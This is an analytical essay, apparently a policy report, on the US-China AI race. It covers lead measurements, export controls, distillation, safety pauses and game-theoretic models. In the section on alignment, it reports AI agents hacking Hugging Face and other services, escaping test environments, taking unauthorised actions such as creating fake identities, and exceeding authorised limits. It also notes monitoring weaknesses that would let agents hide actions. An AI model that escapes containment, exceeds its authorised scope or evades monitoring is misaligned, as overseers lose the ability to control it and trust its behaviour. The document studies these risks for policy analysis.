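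The multi-sovereign deterrence proposal would make the threat of sabotage part of a treaty. An international organisation would gather most of the world's AI computing power at a few monitored sites. Member countries could vote to switch off the chips remotely, with perhaps as few as 30% of them in favour. As a last resort, a country could bomb the sites, which would be far from cities. Rivals would know where the most important targets were, and neither a great power nor the organisation itself could easily use the chips to dominate everyone else. With such a low voting threshold, though, a minority could also threaten to shut down useful work to get its way on something else.

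The hardest part of the proposal is getting the United States and China to join. Countries such as France and Britain would warn them in advance that dangerous AI work outside the common project might lead to sabotage or, eventually, missile strikes. For the threat to work, an American president would have to believe that France might bomb data centres belonging to its most powerful ally. Mazarr doubts that the United States and China can credibly threaten each other, and this threat is even less credible than theirs.

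Preparing for sabotage could also make a treaty harder to reach. A government that found foreign malware in its data centres might refuse to let in inspectors from the country that put it there. It might also move its chips underground, as a country expecting an air strike would. A treaty negotiated before governments moved their chips would have a much better chance of working, because inspectors could still find them.

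## Whether a lead can be kept and turned into dominance

Sabotage and preventive war are tempting mainly because the leader in AI might come to dominate everyone else. Whether it could depends on how far ahead it is, whether the gap will grow, and whether a gap of that size would give it power over other states. A country might have a large lead that soon disappears, or stay ahead for decades without being able to dominate a nuclear-armed rival.

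### How far ahead the United States is

The usual way to measure the gap is to take a new Chinese model and find out when an American developer first released one as good. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. It also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects those results. Two governments run their own tests. The American results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and a similar study of DeepSeek V4. The British ones come from the AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

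| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models, on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber only, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
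| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber only, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's four-month figure comes from a test that favors open models. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results and treated an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. In points, the average gap was about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

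The lag of open models is only a rough guide to the gap between countries, because some open models are American, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. If a Chinese company stopped publishing its best model, the open-model lag would grow even though China had not fallen behind. The lag would drop to zero without any Chinese progress if an American company published its best model, although Chinese developers could then download it. The two gaps have been similar lately because the best open models are Chinese.

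Both kinds of lag probably understate the American lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for this.

The measured gap between models also depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. Both models are close to the top score on GPQA Diamond, so it can't show much difference between them, and no developer could have trained on PortBench. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, estimates that public tests understate the lag of open models by almost a factor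 of two. It also warns that outside companies may run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

AISI's result is narrower, covering only hacking. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI found the same match in separate cyber tests. AISI also gave the models a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so China seems to have been catching up in hacking. But AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, or assuming that open models will soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

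News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring of 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). In the ranking of models by users' votes that the article cites, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and ByteDance's had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7%. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6% even though the models were the same. By the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means that users would choose the American model about 56% of the time.

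Bloomberg Intelligence uses a different measure of the AI gap between the US and China, which fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). GLM-5.2 came out in June, so one release may explain much of the fall.

All these measurements estimate how long ago American models were as good as today's Chinese ones. A government deciding whether it can safely slow down needs a forecast of how long Chinese models will take to become as good as today's American ones. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that these are different quantities. Suppose American models score 60 points and have been gaining two a month, while Chinese models score 48. The Chinese models are six months behind, but if they gain only one point a month, they will need a year to reach 60.

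A better measurement would be the time a Chinese model takes to reach a fixed American score on a private test. Mythos Preview's 80% on PortBench is a good target because developers can't train on the answers. The older estimates would still hold if a Chinese model took seven or eight months from April 2026 to match that score, but they would be much too low if it took 14 months.

Even if we knew the exact size of the lead, we would not know whether it was large enough. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks said while advising Trump on AI that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." His estimate fits the measurements, but they don't show that every month counts. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had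 a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

### What the American advantage in chips is worth

The American lead over China in AI is smaller than one would expect, given how much more compute the United States has. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with compute, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The think tank estimates that Chinese developers make up half of that lead by copying American models.

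The Federal Reserve estimated in October 2025 that the United States had about 74% of global compute, according to Just Security. That would be at least 2.8 times China's share, and more if other countries own part of the remainder. A ratio of 16 to 1 would leave China with less than 5% of the total, so the two estimates may cover different things.

If a 16-fold compute advantage gives the United States a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. Halving the advantage to 8 to 1 would shorten the lead by about three months. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Twelve months is plausible if copying stops, but by the same calculation, 24 would require an advantage of about 170 to 1 even with no copying, unless something other than compute also held China back.

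### What could widen or close the gap

#### AI that speeds up AI research

CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the gap may be growing because American companies are using AI to develop their next models faster. Measuring the gap in months can hide this. Suppose an American company's AI doubles the speed of its research, and a Chinese company builds an equally useful AI six months later. During those six months, the American company makes as much progress as it used to in a year. The Chinese company is still six months behind, but the difference between their models has doubled.

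Patell and Guest raise the possibility that a small lead in ability could become a very large one if each improvement speeds up the next. The effect would weaken if researchers ran out of easy improvements or did not have enough chips for their experiments. A shortage of chips would hurt Chinese companies more. But followers benefit from research that others have already done, since they can skip the methods that failed.

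#### Export controls and Chinese chips

A US rule of 16 November 2026 tightened controls on overseas data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, and that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has suffered delays. If Chinese companies rented half their compute abroad and lost all of that rented compute, the American compute advantage would double, which would add about three months to the lead.

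The effect of the new rule depends partly on how many Nvidia H200 chips the US government lets Chinese companies buy, because they could use those chips to replace some of the compute they can no longer rent.

China's own factories are the other possible replacement. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that they can't produce enough to matter by 2027. Huawei can design chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but it has relied on TSMC in Taiwan for advanced silicon wafers. As controls tighten, it can get only what it smuggles, while the Chinese manufacturer SMIC tries to make a substitute. Controls could slow China for several years but help it in the end, because they give companies a reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. Ahmed reports that DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei's chips.

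A lack of money also constrains China's AI companies. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because most give away their best models. Talent is less of a constraint, and more of the top AI researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in China now stay there to work.

#### Copying from a model's outputs

A developer copies an AI model this way by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that this can help in the first phase of training, when a model learns from enormous datasets, and in the later phase that refines its behaviour. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such exchanges. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a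 campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges.

These counts come from the American companies themselves, which want the government to restrict their competitors. But the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* also found Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to copy the reasoning of leading models, including ways to avoid detection. Researchers linked to the armed forces, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote much of this work.

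Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that copiers now collect 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in under 1%. ChinaTalk doubts that this will be enough. Resellers in China still offer access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through foreign intermediaries, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

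Companies also can't hide everything a coding agent does, because it edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer. A Chinese developer can record those actions and train on them. Coding is the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so this could weaken the advantage American companies hope to gain from automation.

Copying has a limit, though. A developer that learns mainly from another company's released models will find it hard to overtake that company.

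#### Theft

Stealing a model's weights would be faster and more complete than copying its answers, and the thief might get the model before its release. But the thief would still need chips to run the model and train the next one. With a sixteenth of the leader's compute, it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies, and it would fall behind again when the leader built a better model. To keep up, it would have to keep stealing weights or also learn the research methods, which stay useful for longer because developers can apply them to future models.

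#### A test in 2027

The new defences against copying and the rule on overseas data centres can test these explanations. If the Institute for Progress is right and the measures work, the measured lag should rise from about seven months towards 13 over the next year or so. If it stays at seven, either Chinese companies have found ways round the restrictions or they never depended on American help as much as the estimate implies. An American slowdown would make the result harder to interpret. A Chinese model that matched the frontier after training only on Chinese chips, without copying, would be strong evidence that the lead won't last.

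### From a lead to dominance

Patell and Guest define a decisive strategic advantage as being able to get what one wants "across all levers of power" indefinitely. Winning one war or having the most profitable AI companies would not meet this standard.

The main argument that AI could give a country this much power starts with an intelligence explosion. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Aschenbrenner also assumes a tenfold speed-up in his Gulf War comparison, and a lead of two or three years in superintelligence.

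The measured lead is much shorter than he assumes. If AI made research ten times faster, a seven-month lead would give a country about six years' worth of extra research, and a 13-month lead would give it about 11. A country with a seven-month lead would need AI that sped up weapons research by a factor of roughly 35 to 50 to match the Gulf War's gap of 20 to 30 years. That might happen, but the survey is not evidence for it. The country would also have to build the weapons before its rival caught up.

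#### The nuclear obstacle

A nuclear-armed rival could retaliate even if its other forces were decades out of date. Patell and Guest note that a dominant state would need to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept, which requires several difficult technologies to work at once. If a rival had 300 warheads that could reach American cities, a first strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 15. If missile defences then stopped 90% of those, an average of 1.5 would still get through. To reduce that to an average of one warhead per hundred such wars, the strike would have to destroy 99% of the warheads and the defences would have to stop about 99.7% of the rest.

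In a 2025 RAND volume, Fearon argues that the rival could make this harder still by taking countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. It could build more launchers, for example, or add decoys. It would need only a few warheads to survive, so it would not have to match the leader's technology. AI might also make some nuclear forces harder to destroy.

Others think it is useless to reason about superintelligence this way. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh write that it would have powers people have traditionally attributed to gods. Rendall and colleagues compare guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were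 before modern medicine.

If nobody can predict what superintelligence will do, nobody can promise that it will find every nuclear-armed submarine. Other governments still have good reason to worry, since even a small chance of losing their nuclear deterrent would be alarming. But that uncertainty gives the United States little reason to expect dominance. A strategy that relies on winning needs much stronger evidence than a decision to prepare for the possibility that another country might win.

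A leader could gain a great deal even if it couldn't disarm its rivals. Patell and Guest mention devastating cyberattacks and well-designed influence campaigns, and a richer economy would also give the leader more to offer allies. But a rival still able to destroy the leader's cities could refuse demands that threatened its own survival.

#### How long dominance would last

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The leader would then have to use its power quickly, perhaps by forcing rivals to stop their AI projects. Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect to catch up or to gain strategic advantages outside frontier AI. A temporary advantage could still change the world permanently if the leader used it to disarm everyone else, but the leader would have to overcome nuclear deterrence while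 the lead lasted.

A state gains little from winning if it loses control of its AI, so its lead must last long enough to control the AI, build the weapons and use them.

Some evidence about whether a lead can be turned into dominance should appear before anyone builds superintelligence. If AI is going to transform warfare within months, armed forces that use it heavily should start to design and produce new weapons much faster than before. Navies can use exercises to test whether AI helps them find their own submarines, and governments can test missile defences against realistic attacks that include decoys. The results would probably be secret, so other countries may not learn them.

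Failures in these tests would be strong evidence against a decisive advantage, but successes would leave doubt. An exercise can't show that a real first strike would find every enemy launcher, and a handful of surviving warheads could destroy several cities.

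## How much time safety needs, and whether leaders slow down

A leader that wants to control its AI before relying on it has to finish the safety work while it is still ahead. How long that takes depends on how hard alignment is. If it takes a few extra weeks, almost any leader has time for it. If it takes a year or two, the leader needs a long lead and a way to hold back its competitors at home. If it takes decades, no lead will last long enough, and a halt helps only if every country able to build advanced AI takes part.

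People who agree about China can still disagree about strategy because they have different estimates of how much time safety needs. Suppose two American officials both distrust Beijing and think the United States is seven months ahead. One thinks safety needs six weeks, so he wants to keep racing and slow down briefly near the end. The other thinks it needs ten years. She would accept even a bad treaty, because she expects that if the United States wins the race, it will lose control of the AI it builds. Better intelligence about Chinese data centres would not settle their disagreement.

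Amodei is closer to the first official. He writes that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, inspect them and hold them back, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Zvi calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Zvi also sees no reason to assume that Amodei would notice if he were wrong. That is a serious problem for anyone planning a pause, because a developer needs some way to tell when the safety work is finished, and a model that behaves well only when it is being tested would make unfinished work look finished.

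### Signs that alignment is hard

The best-known evidence is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which also broke into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August essay by Zvi, adds that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and that the company found out only after the attack.

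Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also had models escape from test environments. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

These incidents are clearer evidence that containment was poor than that alignment is hard. Containment means keeping an AI from acting outside the space its developers allow, whatever it is trying to do. Developers already know many ways to improve it, such as cutting internet connections and monitoring the messages agents send each other. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so hacking the wrong computers does not prove that they had goals of their own. Most of the 19 actions in the British count came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but without knowing how many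 tests each model took, it is hard to tell whether Mythos 5 is more dangerous.

Still, a developer with well-aligned agents would depend less on containment, and containment gets harder as agents improve. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then strengthened its defences and had teams of agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in its own defences, but more capable agents might find others, so it will probably have to repeat the work for each new generation.

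The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra bears more directly on alignment. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. This shows that a leading developer could not fix the problem by its own deadline, but not whether the fix needs another month or five years. It is also partly good news, because the tests caught the problem before release.

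OpenAI has also admitted that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If that continues, researchers will need more time with each model just to find out whether it is safe.

### Signs that alignment is manageable

Developers are more reassuring about the models they have already built. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor, is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Anthropic published a report in August and said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if the safeguards in the report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

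Both companies are assessing their own work and have products to sell, but their risk reports still have some value. Zvi, who is usually hard on both companies, finds that the reports often contain embarrassing and alarming admissions, which a purely promotional document would leave out. The larger weakness is that each claim covers a particular model, and progress on one model may not carry over to the next. GPT-6 Astra improved at staying within its authorised scope, but its successor fell short on the same measure.

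Anthropic's conclusion also depends on people following the safeguards. A company can write a good plan and then misconfigure a server, as OpenAI did in September. If most of the danger comes from mistakes like that, Amodei is right that better operations can remove much of it, and the work may take only months.

Automation could shorten the work further. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as hundreds of outside testers could. It called this a research problem and was only moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after building an automated testing system.

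This is a rare example of a safety project with a known start and finish. It took about seven and a half months, roughly as long as the measured American lead over China. The staff also had other work, so a company in a hurry might have finished sooner. But the project had a clear measure of success, because a safeguard either stops a forbidden request or lets it through. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model would still obey people once it was much more capable than they are. Automated research will probably speed up alignment work most where researchers can already tell a good answer from a bad one.

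The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that developers can fix many of the known containment failures in weeks or months. Nobody has good evidence about how long it would take to align superintelligence. Amodei's estimate of a year or two and Barnett and Scher's estimate of decades are both judgements about models that don't exist yet.

### What developers did under pressure

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve, and withdrew the promise before anyone had seen it tested. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of Anthropic's explanation, which concerned what would happen if one developer paused by itself. A developer that keeps a promise to stop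 alone gives up the most when its competitors are close.

Both companies nevertheless slowed some of their work later that year.

| When (2026) | Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some of its riskier work | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
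| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI said it paused in August mainly because of the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. During the two-week pause, it improved the isolation of its training systems, expanded monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. About a month later, another model got onto the internet. The pause may have prevented other accidents, but it did not make containment reliable.

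Outsiders also have little evidence about how well the September repairs worked. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two safety research groups, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but neither group had verified this.

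Anthropic's November delay was different because no accident prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

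All these pauses lasted weeks, and other work continued. OpenAI kept running smaller experiments in August. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay. METR had estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks of the year would still make as much progress in the other 46 as it would have made in 92 weeks at the previous year's pace.

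It is hard to tell how much the pauses hurt the companies. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with safety. Even if investors welcomed a six-week delay, they might react differently to a year-long one.

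One objection in the same post is that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original training date. The delay was probably real, because the company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. But Anthropic alone still decides the delay's length and purpose.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. OpenAI's own complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards supports him. A company in that position may pause for less time than it thinks wise, and its competitors may too, for the same reason.

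Leaders do slow down, at least when an accident has frightened them or when they can delay briefly without losing their lead. No leading developer has yet paused for safety long enough for a close competitor to overtake it. In the longest delay, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. Amodei later said that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a company can delay a release without slowing its research.

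### A year or two against a few months

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment research, but he says American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

The table shows how far ahead a leader would be after stopping for safety work, if its competitor continued at the same speed. The starting leads are three months over another American company, seven months over China (the measured lead), and roughly 13 months over China (ChinaTalk's estimate of the US lead if China could not follow American work).

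| Time spent on safety | 3-month lead | 7-month lead | 13-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.5 months ahead | 5.5 months ahead | 11.5 months ahead |
| 6 months | 3 months behind | 1 month ahead | 7 months ahead |
| 1 year | 9 months behind | 5 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| 2 years | 21 months behind | 17 months behind | 11 months behind |

To gain the same amount of extra time for safety work, a leader gives up as much of its lead by slowing down as by stopping. Suppose it works at half speed for two years. It makes one year's worth of progress, so its safety researchers gain an extra year before the next dangerous capability arrives. A competitor at full speed makes two years' worth of progress and closes the gap by a year, as it would have if the leader had stopped for twelve months.

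The leader would lose less of its lead if the competitor slowed down too, as China might if it had fewer new American models to learn from. If, for illustration, this reduced China to three-quarters of its normal speed, it would make 18 months' worth of progress over the two years and close the gap by only six months. A seven-month lead would shrink to one month.

The bottom row of the table is also too pessimistic in assuming that a Chinese company that caught up would keep advancing just as quickly with nobody left to copy. Zvi doubts that China would then advance the frontier much. A leader that relied on this would still be giving up its safety margin in the hope that its competitor was weak.

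A leader can also devote more people and computing power to safety instead of more time. If twice as many researchers could do two years of work in one, the leader would need a much shorter delay. This works for problems that teams can divide, such as testing thousands of possible attacks, but it helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Safety work may also have to be repeated. Five six-week pauses would use up a seven-month lead, unless the leader regained some ground in between. Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. A company that built three such models in a year would lose six to nine months if it made no progress while waiting, but the real loss would be smaller because its researchers could keep working with older models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait,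 which would delay it by at most six weeks for three models. The wait doesn't apply to safety research, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

### What a lead can pay for

A lead of about seven months over China leaves enough time for work that takes weeks, such as repairing test environments, protecting model weights and testing a new model thoroughly. It might leave enough time for one project of up to six months. This assumes that the measured lead is accurate, that nobody steals the leader's models and that China does not speed up. It also assumes that no American competitor takes advantage of the delay. That last assumption is unsafe for delays longer than a few weeks unless a law binds all the American developers.

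To gain one extra year, the United States would have to bind its own companies and either stop Chinese companies from following its work, which might stretch the lead to 13 months, or slow them down in some other way. Even then it would finish the year barely ahead, with no time left to build and use the defences that the lead was meant to make possible. A second year would require China to slow down as well, whether by agreement, out of fear or for lack of chips.

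If alignment takes decades, even a lead several times longer than today's would not be enough. A leader could still stop, but others would eventually reach the same dangerous point unless they stopped too.

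## Whether racing is the rational choice for rival states

A leader that stops for decades needs its rivals to stop too, and each rival will consider what it could gain by carrying on. Aschenbrenner thinks this rules out a treaty because, even if the United States and China would both be better off without a race, each would do better still by racing while the other held back. His critics think that holds only if winning is worth the danger. They argue that a government frightened enough of losing control of its AI would gladly stop if it was sure its rival had stopped too. Both sides use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

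### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, although both would have done better if both had kept quiet. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint but will not restrain itself if it expects the other to race. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone.

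The table gives one state's score in each situation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the prisoner's dilemma scores to describe the view they reject. Katzke and Futerman use the trust dilemma scores for their own view, though their printed table seems to list the two players' scores in the wrong order.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
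| Both states hold back | 3 | 10 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

If China holds back in the prisoner's dilemma, the United States scores 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing, so it races. If China holds back in the trust dilemma, the United States scores 10 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it holds back. If China races, the United States does better by racing in both games. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is the only stable outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust dilemma, mutual restraint is also stable, and both states prefer it.

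A treaty is therefore much harder to make work in a prisoner's dilemma than in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that China has stopped does not persuade the United States to stop, because a rival that has stopped is easy to beat. The treaty needs punishments large enough to make stopping the better choice, and they must take effect before the cheat has won. In a trust dilemma, each side only needs enough confidence that the other will hold back, which even imperfect inspections can provide. With Katzke and Futerman's scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

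### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that many later authors build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

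If the maximum capability is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in ability. In that case, two complete enemies (*e* = 1) who know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such enemies it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity (*e* = 0.5), both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

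The race can also become more dangerous when rivals know each other's capabilities. If two enemies know exactly how capable each of them is, the chance of disaster in the model rises from 50% to 67%. A leader that sees a competitor close behind cuts its precautions until the competitor no longer gains by cutting its own. Better measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models might have the same effect when the gap is small. But Armstrong and his co-authors point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

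In this model a disaster is never worse than losing to a complete enemy, since both are worth 0. That is a strange way to value human extinction, and it removes the main reason a state might have to hold back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) leaves out even more. It measures a state's security by its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Because catastrophe does not appear in this formula, the paper inevitably concludes that the arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. It justifies the omission by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a future one. Coming later does not make a danger small, though some officials may well think that way.

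### The Manhattan trap

The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the first country to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that, if they are true, a race is self-defeating.

China would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but the data centres and their electricity use would be hard to hide. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but then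 the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security would help stop Chinese spies from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to use force.

The same assumptions make it harder to keep control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires a sudden rise in the AI's power, which would give researchers the least time to find new ways of controlling it. An AI able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the country that built it. Even if people kept control, the few in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese, which would make a coup easier.

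Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer not to build superintelligence if these dangers are "non-negligible". This follows if governments care only about survival, because they would then gain nothing from winning that they couldn't get from mutual restraint. But in Aschenbrenner's account, the leading country also gains rapid economic growth and the power to set terms for everyone else. A government that wants those things may accept a small chance of disaster, so the size of the risk matters. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how large it is.

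They also show how a government that fears extinction might still build superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad should build. A treaty could reverse that decision only if it cut the chance of China building to below 10%.

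Arms control treaties are rare even when an arms race harms both sides. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help an enemy. Katzke and Futerman adopt this explanation but expect less of a problem with superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. That is optimistic, since the same data centre can do both kinds of work.

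### How dangerous must a race be?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and lower its scores for racing. Mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not achieve dominance. A state whose rival holds back now scores 3 whatever it does. But if its rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is never the worse choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on deterrence and cooperation to make rivals less likely to race. Like other critics of racing, they also warn that a state can cause the race it fears.

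These scores only rank the outcomes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post, works out how large the risk has to be. It assumes that a state which builds alone wins for certain and that nothing changes if nobody builds. The race turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma when the chance of doom exceeds

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of doom).

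If doom is as bad as winning is good, racing is a losing bet only when the chance of doom exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

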